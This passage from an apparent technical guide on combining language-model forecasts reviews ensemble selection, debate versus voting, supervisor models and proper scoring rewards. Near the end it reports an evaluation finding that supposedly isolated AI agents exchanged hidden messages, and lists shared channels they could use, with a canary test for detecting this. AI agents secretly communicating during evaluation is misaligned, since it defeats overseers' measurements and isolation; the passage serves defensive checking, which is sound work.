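The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To see how much each model mattered, Aitchison and colleagues removed it and found the best combination of the rest.

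| Model removed | Points lost by the best remaining team |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could replace each other, so removing either one barely reduced the combined forecast's accuracy, though a team could not necessarily drop both.

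The gap of 1.7 points is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 1.2% more probability. Aitchison and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They consider the order of the models reliable and the sizes of the gaps rough, but with so few questions the order could be partly luck. The company also stands to gain from the finding that specially trained models add value.

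Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) reached a less favourable result for mixed teams in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers to questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For a typical model, thirty answers to the same question were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones and reduced the error by 1.7%. Most of the error was the model's average error on that question, which further samples cannot remove.

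Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average for five teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error closely followed its members' average error (a correlation of 0.98) and had little relation to how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

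The difference in results probably reflects how much the models differed in accuracy. Mantic's five models scored within a few points of one another, so choosing a model that disagreed with the rest meant giving up little accuracy. In the estimation study, the best model's team was off by about 1.6 orders of magnitude on average, while the five similar models were each off by 2.1 to 2.3. Less correlated errors did not make up for that gap. A builder should therefore compare accuracy first and use error correlation to choose among models that are about equally accurate. The estimation study tested only fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off, so its figures may not apply to the leading systems.

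### Selecting by mutual information

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) chooses models by mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the truth. On a yes/no question with even odds, a model that is always right provides one bit of information, and a model that guesses provides none. A model that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits. Adding a copy of that model leaves the total at 0.28, but adding a model that is right only 70% of the time raises it to 0.35 if its errors are independent of the first model's.

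Their method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead:

1. Start with the model whose answers supply the most information about the truth on past questions.
2. For each remaining model, estimate how much information it would add to the models already chosen.
3. Add the model with the largest gain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent, the best choice is the most accurate models. This is because randomly reversing some of a model's answers can reproduce the accuracy of a weaker one. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, reversing a random one in six of its answers makes it right 70% of the time. The 80% model therefore contains all the information that a 70% model could supply, and replacing the weaker model with the stronger one cannot hurt. The argument fails if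 errors are correlated, because the reversed answers would not have the same relation to the other models' errors as the weaker model's answers do.

They also calculate how much adding models can reduce the error when correlation remains. They assume that each language model has a hidden score on each question, which partly reflects a difficulty that all the models share. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If every model is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.55, even an unlimited number of models combined in the best possible way would be wrong 12.8% of the time.

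In a test on medical questions with 12 models, the greedy method had an error rate of 16.3% with five models, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one reported example, the greedy method's five models came from four companies, while the four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. Another method, which penalised similar answers without accounting for shared errors, did worse than both because it chose weak models just for being different.

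In the same example, the best single model was wrong on 16.9% of the questions, and adding four more models lowered the error rate by only about half a percentage point. The method also needs many past questions, because twelve yes/no models can produce 4,096 patterns of answers, most of which will be rare. On a second dataset, the error rate was 14.1% with six models but 17.1% with all thirteen.

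Forecasts make this problem worse because a builder would have to sort the probabilities into bands before counting patterns. It is simpler to keep the greedy steps but choose at each one the component that most improves the pool's Brier score.

### How many to include

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included a test of team size. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pro forecasters had not received, then compared the median of the top bots with the Pro team on the questions both had received. A bot therefore could not join a team through luck on the test questions.

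The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots all scored about −2, and the four-bot team did best, though the differences were too small to be meaningful. The score fell as the team grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at about fifty bots. This fits the much worse result for the pool of all 274 bots that summer.

The decline does not mean that ten is a natural limit, because each added bot ranked lower than those already in the team, so size and quality changed together. The top bots may also have had similar errors, since bots from different developers can rely largely on one model. Among the developers who answered Metaculus's survey, the ten with the best results all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for at least part of their final forecasts.

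### A selection procedure

A builder with a record of past forecasts can choose the components as follows:

1. Score every candidate on the same questions, using only those that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs. Drop any candidate that is clearly worse than the leading group.
2. Start with the most accurate candidate.
3. Try adding each candidate to the pool, including another sample from a model already in it, and keep the one that gives the pool the best Brier score.
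4. Continue until the next addition no longer improves the score on newer questions that played no part in the selection.
5. Repeat the process when a provider replaces one of the models.

Small improvements take a long record to confirm. Suppose a fifth component usually differs from a four-member pool by 0.15, so adding it moves the pooled forecast by 0.03. If the pool's Brier score is about 0.16, the change in score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.024. An average gain of 0.002 then reaches twice its standard error after about 580 questions. With a shorter record, the builder can average three or four similarly accurate models from different developers, weighting them equally. The components should receive the same documents during this comparison, because differences in their evidence could otherwise be mistaken for differences between the models.

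### Signs of a redundant ensemble

The easiest sign of redundancy to check is a small spread among the components' forecasts on unresolved questions, which limits how much the pooled forecast can improve on the average component. A builder can also remove one component at a time. If the pooled forecasts barely change whichever component is missing, the components are largely repeating one another.

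The builder can count how often every component was wrong on the same resolved question. If ten components were each wrong 30% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong together on about six questions in a million. If all ten are wrong together on several questions out of a hundred, they share most of their mistakes. When the events are uncertain, some shared misses are only bad luck, so the builder should compare the count with another pool's count on the same questions.

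Another warning sign of redundancy is a pool that does worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These repeated wrong answers are better evidence of redundancy than the lower score, because a vote can also do worse than its best member when many of the others are weak.

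At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's inference that the group has knowledge that is lost in the vote. If each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

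## Letting components discuss, or letting one model decide

In the methods described so far, the components work separately and a fixed rule combines their forecasts. A builder can also let the components read one another's answers and revise their own, or have an additional model read all the answers and make the final forecast. Both methods take more computation than averaging. Most of the evidence on discussion comes from questions with a known right answer, such as school mathematics, so it applies only partly to forecasting.

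### Three procedures

TheSimplest procedure to run, in terms of computation, has each component answer without communicating with the others, and a rule then combines the answers. For probabilities, the rule is an average or a median. For answers from a fixed list, it is a vote, and the most common answer wins. Five components need five model calls, which can all run at once.

In multi-agent debate, the components answer alone and then revise in rounds:

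1. Each agent answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The system shows every agent the latest answers, including its own, and asks for a revised answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A vote or an average combines the final answers.

The agents in this standard version of debate do not argue for opposing sides. In a sparse debate, each agent sees only some of the others' answers. In a centralised debate, one agent merges the answers after each round. Five agents with two rounds of revision need 15 calls. In a full debate, each agent reads all five answers for every revision, so the total reading grows with the square of the number of agents.

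The third procedure adds a supervising model, which reads all the answers and the reasoning behind them and issues the final forecast. It may also look up facts on which the answers differ. In the listing example, the component that forecast 0.9 may have read that the company has hired an investment bank, while the one that forecast 0.6 found no such report. A supervisor can search for the report instead of just averaging the two forecasts.

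### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under a simple model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer never changes. In the model, each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. For example, three identical agents might each start with three green balls for the right answer and two grey balls for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 0.6. In each round, every agent draws a ball, announces its colour and puts it back. Every agent then adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for each of the three announcements, including its own.

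| Right answers announced | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |

If we weight each new belief by its probability, the average is exactly 0.6. Some debates strengthen belief in the right answer and others weaken it, and the two effects cancel out.

The general proof takes one line. If an urn has S balls and the agent's belief is p, then Sp of the balls are green. When N agents with the same belief announce their answers, they add Np green balls on average, so the expected new belief is

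(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale.

Voting does improve accuracy in this model. The majority of the three agents' first answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one agent. With 25 such agents erring independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If the three agents debate for one round before they vote, the majority is right slightly less often, 64.2% of the time, because an unlucky round lowers all three agents' belief in the right answer at once.

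The theorem depends on the assumption that every announcement adds one ball, however good or bad the argument behind it. It therefore describes agents that only count announcements and cannot recognise a sound argument. Experiments would have to test whether language models do more than that.

The proof also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition, but it can fail when the agents differ or when each hears only some of the others. Choi and colleagues show that if different agents all hear one another and start with urns of equal size, the group's average belief still stays constant, although individual beliefs may drift.

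### What happened when language models debated

Choi and colleagues tested two small models separately, running five copies of each on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense, sentence completion and human preferences between two texts. They averaged the accuracy over the seven sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
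| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without contact | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Full debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Full debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote scored higher on average with both models, and more rounds of full debate made the result worse. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from the two mathematical sets. On the other five, the two-round full debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still led on those five, at 66.1% against 64.7%.

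To test the martingale, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' mean accuracy from round to round. It was nearly flat on most sets, as their theorem predicts, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, Qwen's tracked accuracy starts at 54.0%, although single agents averaged 81.4%. This gap suggests that the tracking began after the first exchange. If so, that exchange sharply lowered accuracy, which then levelled off, whereas the theorem predicts no drop.

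Larger models did not give debate a clear advantage over voting. Five copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.3% on school word problems when they voted and 94.0% in their best debate. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored within about 1.5 percentage points of each other on four test sets. Different roles helped in one case, where agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions after debate, compared with 82.4% when they voted.

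Earlier studies reported that debate beats voting, perhaps partly because of the software that extracted the answers from the models' text. When Choi and colleagues used an older extraction method on the word problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Builders comparing the two procedures can look for this problem by checking the answers that the software marks as wrong or unreadable.

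### Discussion with trained confidence

An agent's belief can stop being a martingale if the agent gives more weight to better answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each agent state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and in its theory an answer counts in proportion to that number. Suppose that in the urn example each right answer has a confidence of 8 and adds 0.8 of a ball, while each wrong answer has a confidence of 5 and adds 0.5. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 0.60 to 0.63 in one round. If the wrong answers have the higher confidence, it falls to 0.57.

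Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief rises whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right. Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so the researchers trained the agents with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward combines a term for a right answer with a rescaled log score of the stated confidence. The agents also had to revise their answers after reading the others' answers and confidence, which gave them practice in using the stated confidence.

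Averaged over six sets of questions, this debate reached 75.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 70.9% with Llama 3.1-8B. The vote reached 74.3% and 68.5%, and ordinary debate 70.3% and 66.7%. This debate also beat the vote on two sets the agents had not trained on. On one of them, a set of hard science questions, Llama rose from 29.0% to 35.2%.

Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from discussion. The comparison does not include a vote among the trained agents, which would separate the two effects. In a version of the debate with more varied starting answers, rewarding accurate confidence added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama, compared with training agents to pick the best answer without that reward.

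To get those varied starts, Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. With Qwen, the share of questions on which at least one starting answer was right rose from 79% to 91%. This is useful if the agents can recognise the right answer. It is a poor way to select probability forecasts, because it favours outliers whether or not anything supports them.

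### Discussion with trained critique

Agents can also learn to judge the reasoning they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the urn model by letting each agent add balls of its own after it examines the other answers. Suppose each agent in the example adds two. If critique has no effect, 1.2 of them are green on average and the expected belief stays at 0.60. If critique raises that average to 1.5, the expected belief rises to 0.63. The same advantage of 0.3 balls adds only 0.02 in the next round, because the urn has grown from five balls to ten.

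To train this skill, Liu and colleagues had a model solve a mathematics problem several times. They then gave it one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order, and asked for a final answer. The model earned a reward for right answers both when it worked alone and when it read the two solutions. They compared the trained model with a copy that had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The comparison used five agents, one round of debate and four mathematics tests.

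| Model | Ordinary training, vote | Ordinary training, debate | Critique training, vote | Critique training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

This experiment includes the vote among trained agents, so it shows how much the discussion itself added. For the largest model, the average effect of debate went from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.9. But most of that gain came from three much smaller tests. On the largest test, with 500 problems, debate added only 0.2 points to that model's vote.

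Voting over more independent answers may work as well as debate. When Liu and colleagues tested their best 8-billion-parameter model outside debate, a vote over 32 answers per question (four on the largest test) averaged 65.0%. The five-agent debate produced ten answers per question and reached 61.6%. Because the number of answers differed, this does not show that voting is more efficient, but a builder who can make more calls has reason to try extra samples before adding a debate.

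### When a minority can prove its answer

A vote always rejects a right answer that only one component has found. Discussion can preserve that answer if the other components can check it, for example by running a calculation or opening an official document. Choi and colleagues measured how much a perfect check would help by having any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen and five rounds of full debate, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 83%, compared with 76.9% for a vote.

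That experiment used the answer key, so the method can't be used in practice and its result is only an upper limit. Two practical substitutes had the agents favour the majority answer from the previous round. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached the average accuracy of a simple vote.

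Discussion also lets forecasters share evidence that the others lack. None of these three papers tests this, because their agents answer without separate documents. In the earlier example of separate evidence, three agents each found a different sign of a listing and reported 0.7, although the three facts together support about 0.93. If the agents share the facts, each can work out the higher forecast. Sharing only the number 0.7 does not help, because the others cannot tell whether it rests on new evidence.

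### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater described in November 2025, provides the most detailed test of a supervising model on real forecasts. Ten agents research each question separately, choosing each search based on what they have already found. A supervisor then reads their reasoning, identifies where they disagree and searches for facts that might settle the disagreements, such as how often similar events have happened. It returns a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten agents' forecasts.

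The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor must choose one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches and may revise the mean | 0.1125 |
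| Complete system, after calibration | 0.1076 |

Averaging ten forecasts lowered the score by 0.0042, and the choice between mean, trimmed mean and median hardly mattered. On a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts, and adding more, up to fifteen, helped slightly.

A supervisor that did not search did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. The version that had to choose one of the ten forecasts picked one of the three least accurate, or one tied with them, on 7.2% of questions. When it searched first, this fell to 4.6%.

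The searching supervisor improved on the mean's Brier score by 0.0015, which is too small to be reliable on 498 questions. If the difference in Brier score per question has a standard deviation of 0.03, a gain of this size reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,600 questions. Extra searches also create more chances to find an article that reveals the outcome of an old question. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked such information. They found that the leaks had almost no effect on accuracy, but they tested this without the supervisor.

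The final step, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by a fixed √3, or about 1.73, which turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.8 into 0.92. This is meant to correct language models' tendency to hedge towards 0.5. A multiplier fitted to other questions from the same benchmark gave almost the same result, 0.1071, while one fitted to a different benchmark gave 0.1104.

Calibration seems to have contributed more than the supervisor. Calibrating the plain mean by scaling it lowers its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, the same score that Alur and colleagues give for the complete system. Their figures therefore show no benefit from the supervisor once the forecast is calibrated. Search had a larger effect than either step. Without it, the mean of the agents' forecasts scored 0.1230.

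The complete system scored slightly better than the superforecasters' median, which scored 0.1110, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). On the harder set of market questions, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106. A weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price, with about two thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

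### What contact costs

Discussion can lead agents to make the same mistake. When five Qwen agents answered arithmetic questions separately, their vote was right on 99% of questions, because agents working alone usually make different mistakes and the right number still gets the most votes. After two rounds of full debate, the vote was right on only 76% of questions, and after three rounds on 67%. A likely reason is that some agents gave up right answers after reading wrong ones.

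Even when each agent's accuracy holds steady, discussion can weaken the final vote by making the answers more alike, which lowers the effective number of forecasters. Liu and colleagues use this effect to explain why accuracy often rises for the first round or two of debate and then falls. The benefit of critique shrinks with each round while the answers keep converging. Accuracy followed this pattern on three of their four tests.

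Confident errors spread most easily, because a component that is confident in a false report can pull the others towards it. Confidence therefore helps a group only if it tracks accuracy. A supervising model can also be confident in a false report, and there is no later vote to correct it.

Discussion also removes information that the aggregator could have used. If three agents report 0.9, their agreement may be evidence if they forecast independently, but not if two of them moved to 0.9 after reading the third. In that case, extremising the average would count the third agent's evidence again. The builder should save every forecast made before the first exchange, to measure each component's separate record and to check later whether the discussion improved on a simple average.

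These measurements are meaningless if the components communicate without the builder's knowledge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation. Builders should therefore verify isolation. Agents that share a folder, a cache or an online account can leave messages for one another even without a direct channel. One test is to put a unique, harmless phrase in one agent's documents and search for it in the others' logs. Finding no match does not prove isolation, so the builder should also block the shared channels.

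### Which procedure to use

Averaging the forecasts without letting the components discuss them is the best default, especially for repeated samples based on the same documents. Five to ten samples capture most of the benefit. The builder can then spend money on better search or fit a calibration step at almost no cost. In the AIA Forecaster, better search and calibration each improved accuracy more than the supervisor did.

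Debate is worth trying when the agents hold different evidence, can check one another's claims, or have been trained to do so. One round is a sensible start. The agents should exchange sources and reasons as well as probabilities, and there should be few enough agents that each can read every answer in full. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from five to seven, they had to shorten the answers to fit the model's input limit. Many answers were cut off, and accuracy fell on some tests.

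A supervisor uses less compute than a full debate because only one model has to read all the answers. It is most useful when the forecasts disagree for a reason that a search can settle, such as a disputed date or the exact wording of a rule. The builder can call the supervisor only when the forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount, and keep the average unless it finds a specific fact that justifies a change. To find out whether the supervisor improves the forecasts enough to justify the extra compute, the builder should compare it with an average of the same forecasts on new questions, after calibrating both in the same way.

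## Rewards that make a component report what it believes

Every aggregation rule described so far takes the components' forecasts as given. But if training, selection or weighting rewards components for exaggerating, the aggregator will average exaggerated forecasts.

### Four rewards compared

The simplest faulty reward is absolute error, the unsquared penalty under which a component that believes 0.6 does best to report 1.

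A contest with a single winner has a similar effect, even when the judge uses a proper score. Suppose a developer tests two components on one question, keeps the one with the better Brier score, and tosses a coin if they tie. Both believe the event has a 0.6 probability. If both report 0.6, each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The other then does best by reporting a higher number, such as 0.62, and this continues until both report 1.

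When three forecasters compete, one who reports honestly may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 0.5, for which Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it does not. She would win half the time by reporting 0 or 1. The paper also notes that the winner of a 2017 forecasting contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing the predictions he submitted.

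Exaggeration is less likely to improve a component's score on a longer test. Suppose every event has a 0.7 chance, one component reports 0.7 each time, and another reports 0.9. The second gets the better total Brier score only if more than 80% of the events happen. The chance of that is 15% over ten questions but only about 1% over 100. If a developer tries many prompts on a few questions, the prompt with the best score will probably be one that led the component to exaggerate and got lucky.

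A third faulty reward is the score of the pooled forecast. Suppose a component believes 0.8, its partner reports 0.5, and both receive the Brier score of their plain average. The component's expected score is best when the average is 0.8, but that would require it to report 1.1. Reports can't exceed 1, so its best option is to report 1, which makes the average 0.75. If it believed 0.7 instead, its best report would be 0.9, which makes the average 0.7.

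The cure in all these cases is to reward each component with its own strictly proper score.

| Reward | Belief | Best report | Expected result of honesty | Expected result of best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error (lower is better) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Winner takes all, rival at 0.6 | 0.6 | Anything above 0.6 | Wins 50% | Wins 60% |
| Brier score of an equal average, partner at 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1825 | 0.1625 |
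| Own Brier score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If a component's reward is a rival's Brier score minus its own, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting what it believes, because it cannot change the rival's score. Comparison with rivals is therefore harmless in itself. Rewarding only first place distorts reports because the margin of a win or loss no longer affects the reward.

The reward for the pool's score is harder to judge, because the component that reports 1 does improve the pool, judged by its own beliefs. The reward causes problems when the builder uses the component's forecast for anything else. If the partner fails to answer, the system returns 1 even though the component believed 0.8. The component's record will also make it look overconfident, and any weights the builder fits to that record will be suited to these particular partners.

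### Training a whole ensemble on its joint loss

When both components believe 0.8, the joint reward doesn't determine what each should report, because reports of 0.6 and 1 have the same average as two reports of 0.8. Training several networks together to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction creates the same ambiguity. The usual alternative is to train each network independently on its own loss and average the predictions only afterwards.

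Training components jointly can produce a less accurate ensemble than training them independently, even though joint training optimises the quantity the builder cares about. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using ensembles of three to ten image classifiers and eight network designs. Independent training gave the more accurate ensemble for all eight designs, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. With five copies of a network called ResNet-18, accuracy was 68.1% after independent training and 62.7% after joint training.

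Jeffares and colleagues start their explanation from the identity that the pool's squared error equals the components' average error minus the spread of their forecasts. They extend it to other losses by defining diversity as the average individual loss minus the ensemble's loss. Joint training therefore rewards diversity as well as individual accuracy. Networks can easily increase diversity by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, although the training algorithm produces it without any agreement between the networks.

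They looked for three signs of it on four datasets where networks predict a quantity:

- Diversity rose sharply as training approached the purely joint loss, often well above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Subtracting each network's constant offset from the ensemble's mean, which leaves the pooled prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of that diversity.
- Dropping some networks at random raised the error far more after joint training than after independent training.

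The offsets cancelled less well on new data. On two other image datasets, the gap between training loss and test loss was larger after joint training.

Later work disputes how much of the failure is due to collusion. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the way a joint log score divides the training signal. Each component's share of the signal from an example is the probability it gave to the right answer, divided by the sum of all the components' probabilities for that answer. Suppose two components give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The second needs correcting far more, but its share is only 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. Under independent training, each component's share would be 50%.

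Their remedy is to mix in a little of the individual loss. With nine parts joint loss and one part individual loss, the weak component's share rises to 6%. Jeffares and colleagues used the same objective to move gradually between independent and joint training.

Lin and colleagues tested the remedy on ensembles of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen language model. When they trained eight adapters on Llama 3.2-3B only jointly, one adapter had a share below 1% on 75% of 10,042 test questions. Adding the small individual term improved the pooled log score on new questions for all four language models they tried, and improved it a lot for three. The problem was milder for more capable models.

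One result is hard to explain by collusion. Colluding networks should do well on the training data and fail on new data, but with Qwen3-4B, purely joint training gave the worst joint loss of six mixtures on the training data itself. Collusion may still occur elsewhere, but here the training algorithm had not found a good solution to the problem it was solving.

In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, however, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify speech sounds, words or imagined digits from several brain recordings of the same stimulus. Training on the averaged logits worked best in six of seven settings. With groups of 100 recordings, it identified speech sounds with 64.1% accuracy, against 11.3% for a network trained on single recordings whose probabilities were averaged only afterwards. The researchers argue that such results cast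 doubt on recent explanations of why joint training fails.

But the experiment used one network that processed every recording with the same parameters. It had no separate members that could develop opposite offsets or lose their share of the signal. The recordings were also so noisy that a network could learn little from them one at a time. The experiment shows that a loss on averaged outputs can work well, but it does not test an ensemble of separate networks.

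Independent training is safer for a system that will inspect, reweight or replace its components. If the builder wants the components to complement one another, keeping part of each component's individual loss protects against both proposed faults.

### When accuracy earns future weight

A component's reward may also be its influence on later forecasts. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study components that want the largest possible weight. In their model, each component forms a belief b, reports a forecast p, and has its weight w multiplied by a number f(p, y) once the outcome y is known. Its expected new weight is

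w × [b f(p, 1) + (1 − b) f(p, 0)].

The term in square brackets is the expected score of a forecaster who believes b and reports p, when f is the scoring rule. Reporting its true belief therefore maximizes a component's expected weight exactly when f is a proper scoring rule. An update with this property is called incentive-compatible. The multiplier must also be positive, which rules out the usual log score because it has no lower limit. The multiplier 1 − η(p − y)², based on the Brier score, works for any learning rate η below 1.

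The same result holds for components that collude to raise their total weight. Each weight depends only on its own component's report, so the total is largest when each weight is largest. This argument does not apply if the weights must sum to 1, because they then cannot change independently.

An update based on absolute error, which multiplies a component's weight by 1 − η|p − y|, pushes every report to 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example in which one component believes 0.49 and another believes 1. The first does best to report 0, so the aggregator averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5, while the average of the true beliefs is 0.745.

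Bayesian model averaging has the same fault. It multiplies each component's weight by the probability the component gave to the actual outcome, which equals 1 minus the absolute error. A component that believes an event has probability 0.6 and reports p has an expected multiplier of 0.4 + 0.2p, so it does best to report 1 if training rewards the weight itself. If training instead rewards the logarithm of the weight, the reward is a log score and the component does best to report 0.6.

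Hedge with the Brier score falls between these cases. Its multiplier is e^(−η(p − y)²), which is not a proper score, although it is close to one when η is small. Setting the derivative of the expected multiplier to zero gives

log-odds of p = log-odds of b + η(2p − 1).

| Learning rate | Best report for a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.867 |

Components have almost no incentive to exaggerate when the learning rate is low. The high rates that give the tightest regret bounds with honest components make misreporting more attractive. If components can adapt to the rule, a builder has to weigh tighter bounds against the incentive to misreport.

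### Why absolute error defeats every weighting rule

When components report honestly, Hedge's regret per question shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, even if the builder judges forecasts by absolute error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no weighting rule of the kind they study can achieve this under absolute error when the components seek weight. They measure regret against the components' true beliefs, not their reports. For rules that aren't incentive-compatible, the proof requires some mild technical conditions.

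The problem is clearest when the update uses absolute error. Suppose one component always reports 0 and another always reports 1. Suppose also that the outcome of each question is the one to which the system gave the lower probability, so the system's absolute error is at least 0.5. Finally, suppose the component that turns out right was certain, while the other believed something very close to 0.5 and rounded it. The errors of what the two components believed then add up to about 0.5 per question. After 1,000 questions, the better component's total error is at most about 250, while the system's is at least 500. The system could not have done better, because certain and hesitant components sent it the same reports.

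An incentive-compatible update removes the rounding, but it has to weight components by a proper score while the builder judges them by absolute error. Suppose one component always reports 0.5 and another is always certain and right half the time. Both have an average absolute error of 0.5, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so the first gains far more weight than absolute error would justify. If the first component's forecasts then become bad and the second's become good, the system keeps following the first for too long. Roughgarden and Schrijvers' best guarantee for an incentive-compatible update uses the Brier score and limits the system's long-run loss to 2.62 times that of the best component.

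These are worst cases. In their simulation with ten components whose knowledge came and went at random, incentive-compatible updates had a total loss about 2% above the best component's after 10,000 questions. The update based on absolute error, used with components that rounded their reports, had a loss 15% to 20% above the best component's. After 200,000 questions, the gap was 0.3% for the incentive-compatible updates and 14% for the absolute-error update.

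A builder can avoid the conflict by using the Brier score both to judge the system and to set the weights. The builder can still publish the absolute error, which is easy to explain to users, while keeping it out of the update.

### Weights that sum to 1

A linear pool uses weights that sum to 1, so a component's influence depends on its share of the total. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that a proper score is then not enough to make a component report what it believes. Suppose one component believes an event has probability 0.5 and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first component keeps becomes a larger share. It therefore gains by reporting more than 0.5, which lets it keep more weight in that case. With the multiplier 1 − η(p − y)² and a learning rate η of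 0.5, its best report is about 0.53 when there are three components and 0.62 when there are ten.

Their remedy, the Weighted-Score Update, borrows its payment formula from a betting scheme in which the components stake their weights. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the K components a weight of 1/K.
2. Return the weighted average of their forecasts, or pick one forecast at random with probabilities equal to the weights.
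3. When the question resolves, compute each component's Brier score ℓᵢ and the weighted average m of these scores.
4. Multiply each weight by 1 − η(ℓᵢ − m), and continue with the next question.

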